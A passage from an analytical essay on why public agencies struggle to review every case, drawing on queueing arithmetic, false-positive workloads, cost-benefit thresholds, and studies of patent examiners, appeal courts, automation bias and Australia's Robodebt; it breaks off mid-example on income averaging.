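Naito's main result is that if the workload grows by a steady percentage each year while staffing stays the same, it will reach capacity in ln(capacity ÷ workload) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. An agency with 240,000 cases and capacity for 360,000 would reach that limit in about 4.3 years if cases grew by 10 per cent a year. Hiring five more officers every year would extend this to roughly 7.7 years, while halving the growth rate without hiring would extend it to 8.3.

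With faster growth, even large one-off improvements don't last long. Naito calculates that at 30 per cent growth a year, doubling capacity postpones the problem by only 2.6 years. A tool that halved the reading time would have the same effect. Growth in volume and complexity also compounds, so 10 per cent more cases that each take 10 per cent longer make 21 per cent more work.

The calculation is sound, but few public agencies will see 30 per cent growth for long. Naito had in mind services such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit and AI makes submissions easy to produce. Only a limited number of people can claim a state pension, although each could send more and longer letters. A new law that extends a benefit usually causes one large jump in claims, which an agency can meet by hiring once.

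### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

The time staff spend working on a case is different from the time the case spends waiting. An eviction case that takes 12 minutes to decide, for example, may have waited three months. The Council of Europe (2020) makes this distinction in its report on case weighting, which counts only the time staff spend working.

An agency can have enough reviewers for the year and still keep people waiting, because cases don't arrive evenly. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 cases a day. If 4 cases arrive on Monday and 14 on Tuesday, 4 of Tuesday's cases have to wait, even though the reviewer had time for 6 more on Monday. The busier the reviewer is on average, the fewer quiet days there are to catch up.

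Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the basic case. The average time from arrival to decision, in days, is 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals). With a capacity of 10 cases a day:

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
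| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The last column is the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the average time each case stays (Little's law). Raising arrivals from 9.5 to 9.9 a day adds about 4 per cent to the work but makes the average stay five times as long.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long, that one reviewer works at a constant average speed, and that nobody gives up waiting. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review would be half as long. The averages apply only once the queue has settled, which would take years at 9.9 arrivals a day.

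The most important assumption is that there is only one reviewer. A hundred reviewers sharing one queue could take 950 cases a day, also 95 per cent of their capacity, and the average case would take little more than a tenth of a day. Almost all of that time would be the review itself, because someone would nearly always be about to become free. Large agencies can therefore run much closer to full capacity than the table suggests. They lose some of this advantage when they divide staff by office, grade or specialism, because two or three people may then have to handle every case of a rare type. Cases also tend to arrive together, after a tax deadline, a change in the law or an overnight data match, and a large team is no better protected than a small one against a surge that affects all its members at once.

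When cases arrive faster than they can be reviewed, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average wait. If 11 cases arrive each day and the reviewer handles 10, the backlog reaches 250 after a year of 250 working days, and a new arrival has to wait 25 days. After two years the wait is 50 days. If arrivals then fell to 9.9 a day, the reviewer could clear only one old case every ten days, and the backlog of 500 would take about 20 years to clear. A short surge can leave a long queue in an agency that has enough staff for its normal work but few to spare.

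### Changing what reaches a person

Agencies with automated triage can also shorten the queue by sending fewer cases to it. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the queue is stable only if arrivals times the share that the software refers to people is less than the number of reviewers times the cases each can handle. When reviewers reach their limit, the paper's method lets the software tolerate more errors so that it refers fewer cases. This keeps the queue short, but a staff shortage then loosens the accuracy standard, perhaps without any official deciding that it should.

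*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which software gives each case a risk score and a controller decides whether to let the software handle it or send it to a person. The cheapest policy is a cutoff that rises with the backlog, so a moderately risky case goes to a person when the queue is short and to the software when it is long.

Suppose an agency decides that some cases are too risky to leave to software. If those cases alone arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, no cutoff for human review can keep the queue from growing indefinitely without breaking the agency's own safety standard. This can happen even if the total number of cases stays the same, because software can become less reliable as circumstances change, and more of its decisions then need checking.

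Wang and Rachev use examples such as card fraud and content moderation, where customers may not care much if the cutoff moves. In a benefits office, a moving cutoff would mean that a claim gets human review in a quiet April but not in a busy January. Their model counts the costs of errors, reviews and delay, but not the cost of treating two people with identical cases differently, which a public agency has good reason to avoid.

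### How much work flags create

Agencies often respond to high volumes by reviewing only the cases that software flags. Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Its software flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

- Of the 20,000 wrong claims, it flags 16,000 and misses 4,000.
- Of the 980,000 correct claims, it flags 49,000.
- Staff therefore receive 65,000 flags, of which about a quarter (24.6 per cent) are right.

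Reviewing the flags at 45 minutes each takes 48,750 hours a year, the work of about 41 officers at 1,200 hours each. Reading all million claims for 20 minutes each would take 278 officers, so the software saves a lot of labour, but the agency still needs those 41. If it has only 30, they can examine 48,000 flags a year, and the other 17,000 join the backlog. If managers insist that the 30 officers cover every flag, the time for each falls from 45 minutes to 33.

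When software wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct claims, most of its flags are false positives because correct claims vastly outnumber wrong ones. The hit rate, or the share of flagged claims that are wrong, falls when claimants make fewer mistakes. Suppose the agency improves its forms and the share of wrong claims halves to 1 per cent. The same software now catches 8,000 wrong claims and flags 49,500 correct ones. The hit rate drops from 24.6 to 13.9 per cent, although the software works as well as before and more of the agency's payments are correct.

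The workload falls only slightly. Staff still have to examine 57,500 flags, which takes 36 officers instead of 41, and they find half as many errors. Anyone who judged the unit by its hit rate or the money it recovered would think it was failing.

Fewer false positives would save more time. If the share of wrong claims stays at 2 per cent but the software wrongly flags only 2.5 per cent of correct ones, the total falls to 40,500 flags, which about 25 officers could review, and the hit rate rises to almost 40 per cent. Better software might achieve this without missing any more errors, but a stricter setting on the same software usually can't. For example, a setting that flags 2 per cent of correct claims but catches only 60 per cent of wrong ones would produce 31,600 flags and need about 20 officers. The agency could halve its review staff and truthfully report that its flags had become more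 accurate, with a hit rate of 38 per cent, but it would miss 8,000 wrong claims instead of 4,000.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Even an agency with enough staff to review every case might have better uses for their time. The usual economic rule is to review a case when the chance of correcting an error, multiplied by the loss this avoids, is greater than the cost of the review.

The chance that a review corrects an error is lower than the chance that the decision contains one. If 4 per cent of decisions are wrong and reviewers notice and change half of those, a review has a 2 per cent chance of correcting an error. A reviewer who has no authority to change the result cannot correct it, so under this rule such a review is never worth paying for.

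Suppose a review costs £30 and has a 2 per cent chance of correcting an error. Each uncorrected error costs the agency £200, mostly for handling the complaint and redoing the work, and costs the claimant £2,000. If the agency counts only its own loss, the review is worth £4 (2 per cent of £200), which is £26 less than it costs. Including the claimant's loss raises the value to £44 (2 per cent of £2,200), so the review is worth £14 more than it costs.

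The agency would review cases with at least a 15 per cent chance of a correction if it counted only its own losses, but the threshold would fall to about 1.4 per cent if it counted everyone's. Cases between these thresholds go unreviewed because most of the damage falls on others outside the agency.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to consider costs and benefits to society as a whole, including those that fall on households and other public bodies. But a benefit payment is a transfer, so if £2,000 were wrongly withheld, the government's gain would cancel out the claimant's loss. The £2,000 in the example therefore has to be other harm, such as lost work, the cost of borrowing or illness.

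The guidance allows analysts to give more weight to money that poorer households gain or lose. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. For a group with half the national median income, the weight is about 2.46, so wrongly withholding £1,000 from such a household counts as a loss of about £2,460. That loss is no longer cancelled out by the £1,000 gain to taxpayers on median incomes. Officials must also show the unweighted figures. A separate part of the business case covers the effect on public finances and always includes transfers, so the same mistake appears there as a £1,000 saving.

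An agency that counts only its own money can spend too much reviewing some cases. Suppose a £30 check has a 5 per cent chance of recovering a £1,000 overpayment. The agency can expect to recover £50 on average, which is more than the check costs, but for society the recovered money only moves from one party to another. The check may still be justified, because checks deter fraud and people reasonably want the rules enforced, but the £50 is a poor measure of those benefits.

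Claimants' losses are hard to include in a cost calculation if nobody has measured them, and they are easily counted as zero. The UK government's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* examined debts among people who receive a benefit for looking after a disabled person. Some had given up paid work for fear of another debt. When stress makes a carer unable to continue, the local council may have to provide the care at its own expense. The review quotes a 2019 finding by the National Audit Office that the Department for Work and Pensions did not know how repayments affected carers, and that the law did not require it to find out.

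#### The cost of making others wait

The £30 excludes the delay that each review causes for everyone behind it. Wang and Rachev add this delay to the cost, and it can be very large near capacity. With the single reviewer who handles 10 cases a day, one extra case adds a total of about 2 days to other people's waits when 8 cases arrive daily, and about 38 days when 9.5 arrive. If each day of delay costs a claimant £5, the total cost of a review is £40 at the lower volume and £220 at the higher one, so a review worth £44 is justified only at the lower volume.

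This is an argument for more reviewers as well as for fewer reviews. If a second reviewer shared the queue, the delay an extra case causes to others would cost less than 50p, even with 9.5 cases arriving each day. Each reviewer would be idle about half the time, which managers may consider wasteful. A reasonable compromise might be a second reviewer who does other work when the queue is short. An agency that never considers a second reviewer will conclude that reviews cost too much, when much of the cost comes from its staffing decision.

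When staffing is fixed, a review should also be worth more than the best alternative use of the same time. Pokharel and colleagues analyse a similar problem for caseworkers who can override only a limited number of recommendations. A caseworker should use an override when the gain exceeds the expected value of saving it for later. If most gains are small but a few are huge, it is better to save overrides for the huge ones. An agency should likewise rank cases by the likely loss as well as the chance of error. A 1 per cent chance of preventing a £10,000 loss is worth £100, twice as much as a 10 per cent chance of preventing a £500 loss. A list that ranked cases only by risk of error would put the smaller loss first.

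The rule still leaves out some benefits of review. A reviewer who finds a faulty rule in the software may prevent thousands of errors, so the first few checks on any group of cases can be worth far more than the average check. People may also have a right to a proper decision even if it fails a cost test. The rule is more useful for deciding which cases deserve extra attention than for deciding who can do without a fair hearing.

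### Impossible, too slow or not worth the money

When officials say that they can't review every case, they may mean any of three things:

- **Review is physically impossible.** The work needs more hours than the available staff have, and the agency can't find or train enough people in time. Some decisions, such as whether to approve a card payment, also have to happen faster than anyone could read a file.
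- **Review is possible but too slow.** Staff can keep up with new cases on average, but the queue is longer than people can reasonably wait. Ten days may be fine for a tax query and disastrous for someone who needs money for food.
- **Review is possible but not worth the agency's money.** The agency could hire enough people to review every case in good time, but it expects the reviews to cost more than they would save it.

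The hypothetical agency could not review all 1.2 million cases this year with its 100 officers. If it could recruit and train another 233, it could review every case next year, provided the government paid their salaries. At £50,000 each, these would cost about £11.7 million, or just under £10 per case. The government might reasonably choose not to pay this, but full review would be possible.

British spending rules treat feasibility and value for money as separate questions. Under HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments Guidance* (2023), a proposal is feasible if the government can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time. It is value for money if it does better for the public finances as a whole than the alternatives, including doing nothing. But the guidance also lists high administration costs as a risk to feasibility, so officials could describe an expensive review as infeasible.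 HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) reminds officials to judge value for money partly against ministers' objectives. If a minister's only objective is to recover overpayments, preventing wrong decisions against claimants may count for little.

Officials can sincerely call something impossible when the obstacle is money. A team manager can't increase her own budget, so for her the number of staff is fixed. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture, who blamed a lack of resources, couldn't change that limit either, though Congress and the president could. By the time the public hears the explanation, people can easily lose track of who chose the limit.

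Agencies can also have self-interested reasons to call review impossible when it is only expensive. Calling it impossible tends to end the argument, whereas saying that a review isn't worth £30 invites people to ask whose losses the agency counted. The agency would then have to estimate the harm to claimants, which it may never have measured, and defend that estimate to the people harmed. A manager who wants more staff or new software also has good reason to call the present workload impossible.

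Britain's Department for Work and Pensions aimed to examine half of its Carer's Allowance alerts, according to the charity Carers UK, before the government decided to aim for all of them. The department's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* shows that the equivalent of 48.7 full-time staff investigated earnings alerts in 2023–24, down from 80.92 two years earlier. If those staff were covering half the alerts, the rest would have required roughly 50 more people.

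## Do reviewers make more mistakes when they have more cases?

If the Department for Work and Pensions had asked the same staff to examine every Carer's Allowance alert, they would have had about half as much time for each one. Their decisions might have become worse, or they might have decided just as well in less time. Some agencies and courts have changed how much time officials have for each case in ways that let researchers study the effect. The strongest studies concern officials who had no algorithm to advise them.

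### Patent examiners with half the time

The US Patent Office's time limits come close to an experiment on whether reviewers make more mistakes when they have less time per case. The office allots examiners a set number of hours for each application, depending on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

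In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed nearly 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade, so the result could not come from some examiners being naturally more lenient than others. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within small technical units, so promoted examiners probably did not just receive better inventions.

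Examiners granted patents more often after each promotion. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time allotted for each application roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points in the simplest comparison and by 10.3 points after an adjustment for years of experience. Both increases are large relative to the average grant rate of 68 per cent.

The direction of the change makes sense because patent law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it. She needs almost no written justification to grant one, but to reject an invention as obvious, she may have to find several earlier documents, each covering part of it, and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. These slow rejections declined most clearly after promotions. Examiners also supplied a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that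 they searched less.

Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the extra grants were mistakes or whether junior examiners had been rejecting good inventions. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those the same examiner granted at GS-7. The foreign offices make mistakes too, and most inventors don't apply to all three. The result is still decent evidence that the extra patents were weaker than average, though it can't show that any particular one was invalid.

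The main threat to the study is that promotion changes more than the hours. From the upper part of GS-13, examiners can sign off some or all of their own work, and they might become more lenient when nobody checks it. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, and then tended to fall again as examiners spent longer at the same grade. For supervision to explain this pattern, supervisors would have had to relax at each promotion and then gradually become stricter, which seems unlikely. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally check less as examiners rise, which could account for some of the effect.

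The later fall in grant rates also suggests that experience helps. Examiners who stayed at a grade seem to have learned to build better rejections in the time they had, until the next promotion cut that time again. If every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7, the office would need far more examiners, but Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

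### Appeal judges and a flood of unrelated cases

Patent examiners assess new applications, whereas reviewers in a benefits office more often check a decision that another person or some software has already made. Their work is closer to that of an appeal court.

The effect of caseload is hard to study in courts because busy years also bring different cases. If more of the appeals are weak, judges will reject a larger share even if they read each one as carefully as before. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) addresses this problem by using a surge in appeals against deportation decisions. From 2002, tens of thousands of these appeals reached the US federal appeals courts, and most went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which covers the western states. Total caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40 per cent, while the other courts were much less affected.

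Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, copyright and employment, rather than the outcomes of the immigration cases. The same judges and staff handled both, but the deportation cases should not have affected the merits of the civil appeals. He compared the two courts flooded with immigration cases to nine others.

Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's decision in about 10 per cent of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13 per cent. Three years into the surge, both rates were about 4 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. The rates in the other courts stayed fairly flat. The drop remained when Huang excluded appeals by people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were also busy with the immigration appeals.

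An earlier staffing crisis in the Second Circuit provides a partial check. By early 1998, five of the court's 13 judgeships were vacant because the Senate had not filled them. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up and recovered soon after new judges arrived. Politics is a poor explanation, because the share of Democratic appointees rose both as judges left and as new ones arrived.

Only two courts were flooded, so anything else that happened in both at the same time could distort the estimate. Court records contain little about the strength of each case, so the mix of civil appeals might have changed undetected. Huang found no sudden change in the number filed, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. He also couldn't tell whether judges read less, relied more on their staff or became more willing to reject arguments on technicalities.

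We also don't know whether the missing reversals would have been correct. A judge might uphold a bad decision because, as one former appeals judge warned, reversing it takes a researched opinion that she has no time to write. But deferring can also be sensible, because an appeal judge's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think. Without that time, she could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang's study is therefore stronger evidence that workload changed who won than that it increased the number of errors.

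### How the Board of Immigration Appeals caused the surge

The extra cases came from another attempt to deal with a backlog. The Board of Immigration Appeals, a tribunal inside the US Justice Department, hears appeals from immigration judges' decisions. In February 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, promised to clear about 56,000 waiting cases. In March, the Board extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. A single member would now normally decide cases that previously went to three, and could uphold the immigration judge's decision without giving reasons.

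The Board's output doubled almost immediately, according to the federal courts' newsletter, which Huang quotes. Its membership did not grow to match, and the Justice Department was planning to cut it from 23 to 11. Doubling the same members' output halves their time per case, although replacing three-member panels with single members freed some of their time. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a federal appeals court noted that the member who rejected one man's appeal had decided over 50 cases that day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours. Staff lawyers may have prepared the files, so ten minutes could understate the attention each case received. The court upheld the procedure because the numbers alone did not prove that the Board had skipped the required review.

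The share of appeals that succeeded also fell, from about one in four before the spring of 2002 to about one in ten afterwards, according to a 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association. This is weaker evidence than Huang's, because the Board was working through a backlog that may have contained more hopeless cases than usual. But single members could finish a case fastest by agreeing with the immigration judge, and we would expect a fall of this size if many of them did so.

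People who had lost without an explanation then went to court. The Board was issuing more decisions, and the share that were appealed also rose sharply. Between 2001 and 2005, the Second Circuit's yearly intake of appeals against agency decisions grew by about 2,400, equal to nearly half of its entire previous caseload. In October 2005 the court, which had long offered oral argument in almost every case, created a separate track without it for immigration appeals.

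The Board had saved its own time partly by passing work to people who cost the government more. The reform took up thousands of hours of federal judges' time and, if Huang is right, made people with civil cases unrelated to immigration less likely to win. An agency that measured only the Board's productivity would have missed these effects and called the reform a success.

### The Board tries again

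The Board's backlog grew from 37,285 appeals to 202,946 in the ten years to the end of fiscal year 2025. In April 2025 the Justice Department reduced the Board's permanent membership from 28 to 15. If 15 members each spent 1,200 hours a year on cases and gave every waiting appeal one hour, they would need more than 11 years to clear the backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. Staff lawyers do much of the preparation, so the actual problem is less severe, but 15 members clearly could not review every appeal thoroughly themselves.

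The department responded with the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule from February that made dismissal the normal result. Until then, the Board could dismiss an appeal without considering its merits only for specific reasons, such as a missed deadline or a failure to say what was wrong with the decision. Under the new rule, a single member dismisses each appeal "without further consideration" unless that member refers it to the full Board. A referred appeal is still dismissed automatically unless, within 10 days of its filing, a majority of the permanent members votes to hear it.

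One member of the 15-member Board can therefore end a case, but continuing it takes a referral and eight votes. The rule also cut the deadline for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10, though it stayed at 30 for people whose asylum claims had failed on their merits. Appellants would lose any argument they left out of the initial notice of appeal. In 2024, only a third of people in removal proceedings had a lawyer, and someone without one is less likely to spot a legal error in 10 days.

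The department argued that the Board could then concentrate on new or complex questions without "becoming bogged down" in routine cases. This is a reasonable aim, and it resembles the usual argument for automated triage. But someone has to read an appeal carefully to find out that it isn't routine, and the rule allows very little time for this. A factual mistake can also be obvious to anyone who reads the file but matter legally only to the person facing deportation.

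In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down key parts of the rule on 8 March, the day before they were due to take effect. The judge found that the department should have invited public comments before such a large change. *Federal Court Blocks Key Portions of IFR Changing BIA Appellate Procedures* (2026), a notice from the immigration lawyers' association AILA, lists summary dismissal and the 10-day deadline among the blocked provisions. Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that several parts of the rule were still not in force in June.

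The department has since considered the comments and issued a final version with only minor changes. It takes effect on 17 December 2026, according to *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) on NoticeWatch, an index of federal rules. Valdez's *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* (2026) reports that the final version brings back limits the court had blocked. The court's March ruling was based on procedure and did not decide whether the law allows this kind of dismissal at all, so opponents could go back to court on that question. According to EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, also included the objection that the rule denies people a fair hearing.

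If the rule takes effect, the Board's backlog should shrink. Given the experience of 2002, the federal appeals courts are also worth watching, because a dismissed appeal is a final order that the person can challenge there. The courts would then examine the immigration judge's reasons without any separate reasoning from the Board.

### Disability judges and their quotas

Making refusals quicker saved time at the Board, whereas American disability judges have complained of pressure to approve claims. In 2007 the Social Security Administration told them it expected each judge to complete 500 to 700 cases a year. A judge with 1,200 hours a year for casework would have about 1.7 to 2.4 hours for each case, including the hearing, and a file can contain hundreds of pages of medical records.

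The judges' union sued, arguing among other things that the target encouraged judges to grant benefits to people who didn't qualify. Judges can explain an approval more briefly than a refusal because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, while one who loses can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and perhaps a federal court. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected the lawsuit without using data to test whether the target had this effect.

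The argument is plausible, and it fits what happened at the Patent Office. But the union had an interest in lighter workloads, and a judge's grant rate can be high for many reasons. Official reviews have not settled the question. GAO examined the target in 2021 and found that the agency had not documented how it arrived at 500 to 700. GAO also collected judges' opinions about the pressure they were under, which can help explain low morale but can't show how many decisions the quota changed. A better test would compare the same judge's decisions on similar claims in months when the judge was far behind the target and in months when the judge was ahead.

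### Why software could make the problem worse

For a reviewer who works with software, accepting its decision is even quicker than writing a short one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research in which decision support led to over-reliance and weaker judgement even when a person kept the formal authority to decide.

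A heavy caseload should make this worse, because it leaves officers less time to check each recommendation. In an invented example, an officer needs 20 minutes to check a recommendation properly and 1 minute to accept it without checking. If she has an average of 6 minutes per case, she can check about 26 per cent of her cases and must accept the rest. If her caseload doubles and the average falls to 3 minutes, she can check only about 11 per cent. The share she can check falls by more than half because each case she accepts without checking still takes a minute.

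How many wrong recommendations she finds then depends largely on which cases she picks. If the wrong ones tend to look odd, she can find many of them while checking only a tenth of the files, but if they look like all the others, she will find about a tenth of them. Software that produces a neat summary may make errors harder to spot, because the summary doesn't show that a document is missing.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect of extra work in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a flight simulator in which an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to react to a fault. They caught nearly all of these failures when that was their only task, but missed far more when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the system's reliability had stayed constant. A benefits officer who must watch for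 software errors while answering emails and meeting a daily target is in a similar position, although the study didn't test benefits decisions.

A more recent experiment found less of an effect. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue image consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates on average, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a timed experiment is much shorter than a year of heavy caseloads.

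### Errors that reviewers rarely see

Accurate software can also make checking seem like a waste of time to reviewers. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, an officer who reviews 40 cases a day will see an error about once every two and a half days. If she misses one, she may not find out, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

Even people who are trying hard tend to miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a little like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. People apparently become quicker to decide that nothing is there when they rarely find anything.

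Reading a benefit claim is different from scanning a picture, but it is worth seeing what these figures would mean if they carried over:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors reviewers catch | Errors that remain | Cost per error caught, at £30 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 | £357 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | £4,286 |

The better software still leaves fewer people with a wrong decision, even though rare errors are harder for reviewers to spot. But human review now corrects 7 decisions in every 1,000 instead of 84, and each correction costs 12 times as much. A finance officer who sees those numbers will want to cut the reviewers' time, and they will probably then catch fewer than 7. The agency may still describe the reviewers as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, a kind of reassurance that Ben Green, a critic of human oversight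 rules, considers misplaced.

### When officials disagree with the software

Studies of public decisions give a more hopeful picture of reviewers than these experiments do. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction about someone's performance at work that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

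The second experiment did find selective deference. Participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from a machine or an expert. If real reviewers behave this way, they might correct the software's mistakes about some people and let through the same mistakes about others. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly pursued thousands of families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but a single experiment after the scandal can't show that the scandal caused the difference.

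The result on automation bias is also narrow. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so participants could have trusted both too much. The participants also didn't have a queue of other people waiting for a decision.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions by staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Software shows the staff a risk score for each call. For a time, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the scores without anyone noticing, and the researchers later worked out what those scores should have been.

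The screeners paid attention to the scores, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override the recommendation. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. A reviewer who saw only the score and a summary would have had much less chance of noticing the fault. The fault was not a planned experiment, so the affected calls may have differed from the others in ways that made a wrong score easier to spot.

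Disagreeing with software is useful only if the reviewer is right often enough. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and may override an algorithm's recommendation. Researchers can see whether a released defendant later missed court or committed an offence, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore compared judges who received similar cases but released different shares of them.

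About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that group did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic details. Simply encouraging overrides could therefore make an agency's decisions worse, but banning them would lose the judgement of its best reviewers.

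The child-welfare screeners and the better judges both appear to have gained from information the software didn't have, which takes time to find and consider. A heavier caseload would therefore probably make their judgement less valuable, but neither study measured how their decisions changed when they were busier. Pokharel and colleagues' study of homelessness caseworkers doesn't answer the question either, because a shortage of housing is a different problem from a shortage of reviewers' time, and the caseworkers were not necessarily disagreeing with software.

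There is little field evidence from public agencies on how caseload and algorithmic advice interact. An agency could cheaply produce better evidence by randomly assigning some officers 30 cases a day and others 40, then having a separate team recheck a sample from both groups without seeing the software's recommendation. The difference in uncorrected errors would show the effect of the extra ten cases. Many agencies already change their caseload targets without checking whether errors change.

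### The quicker decision

The evidence supports, with some confidence, the limited conclusion that officials decide some cases differently when they have less time. The patent study and Huang's study both found this using large numbers of real decisions and good comparison groups. In both, officials with less time more often chose the decision that was easier to issue. Patent examiners granted more applications, and appeal judges left more lower court decisions in place.

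Whether overworked officials refuse or approve more people therefore depends on which decision takes less work. One result may need a written explanation, a second signature or a phone call, while the other takes a single click. At the British visa centres, where junior officers' targets counted grants but not the doubtful files they passed to senior staff, time pressure should lead to more grants. If the same officers could refuse with a standard letter but had to write a page to justify a grant, it should lead to more refusals.

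When software flags more cases than staff can examine, how the agency treats the unexamined ones can make a large difference. Suppose the software flags 100 benefit claims, 40 of which are wrong, and staff have time to examine a random half. The 50 unexamined claims will include about 20 that are wrong and 30 that are correct. If the agency keeps paying until someone confirms a flag, it will still be paying the 20 wrong claims for now. If it stops paying until someone clears a flag, about 30 people will lose money they are entitled to.

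## What has happened in welfare agencies?

In Australia and Britain, computers flagged far more benefit claims than staff could examine. Australia's welfare department treated an unexamined flag as a debt unless the claimant could disprove it. Britain's department kept paying the flagged claims, so some carers built up debts for years before anyone told them. The US state of Michigan went further and used a computer system to make findings of fraud. Officials later rechecked tens of thousands of these findings, and the results are unusually direct evidence of how much difference a human reviewer makes.

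### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. The department already compared the income claimants reported with the income employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch meant that the department might have paid someone too much. Staff used to examine about 20,000 of the highest-risk mismatches a year and could ask an employer for payslips before making a decision. An online system took over most of this work and started about 20,000 checks a week.

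The budget made this change almost unavoidable. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces an official summary of the plan, which covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years between 2010 and 2013. The plan was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Staff working at the old pace would have needed about 43 years to get through the mismatches, while the new system needed about 43 weeks. The government could not have promised those savings and kept the old reviews without hiring many more staff. To keep its promise, it also had to save an average of at least A$980 per mismatch, counting all those with an innocent explanation.

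#### How income averaging worked

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The department averaged these annual figures, dividing them by 26 and assuming that the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she has no income. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

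| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
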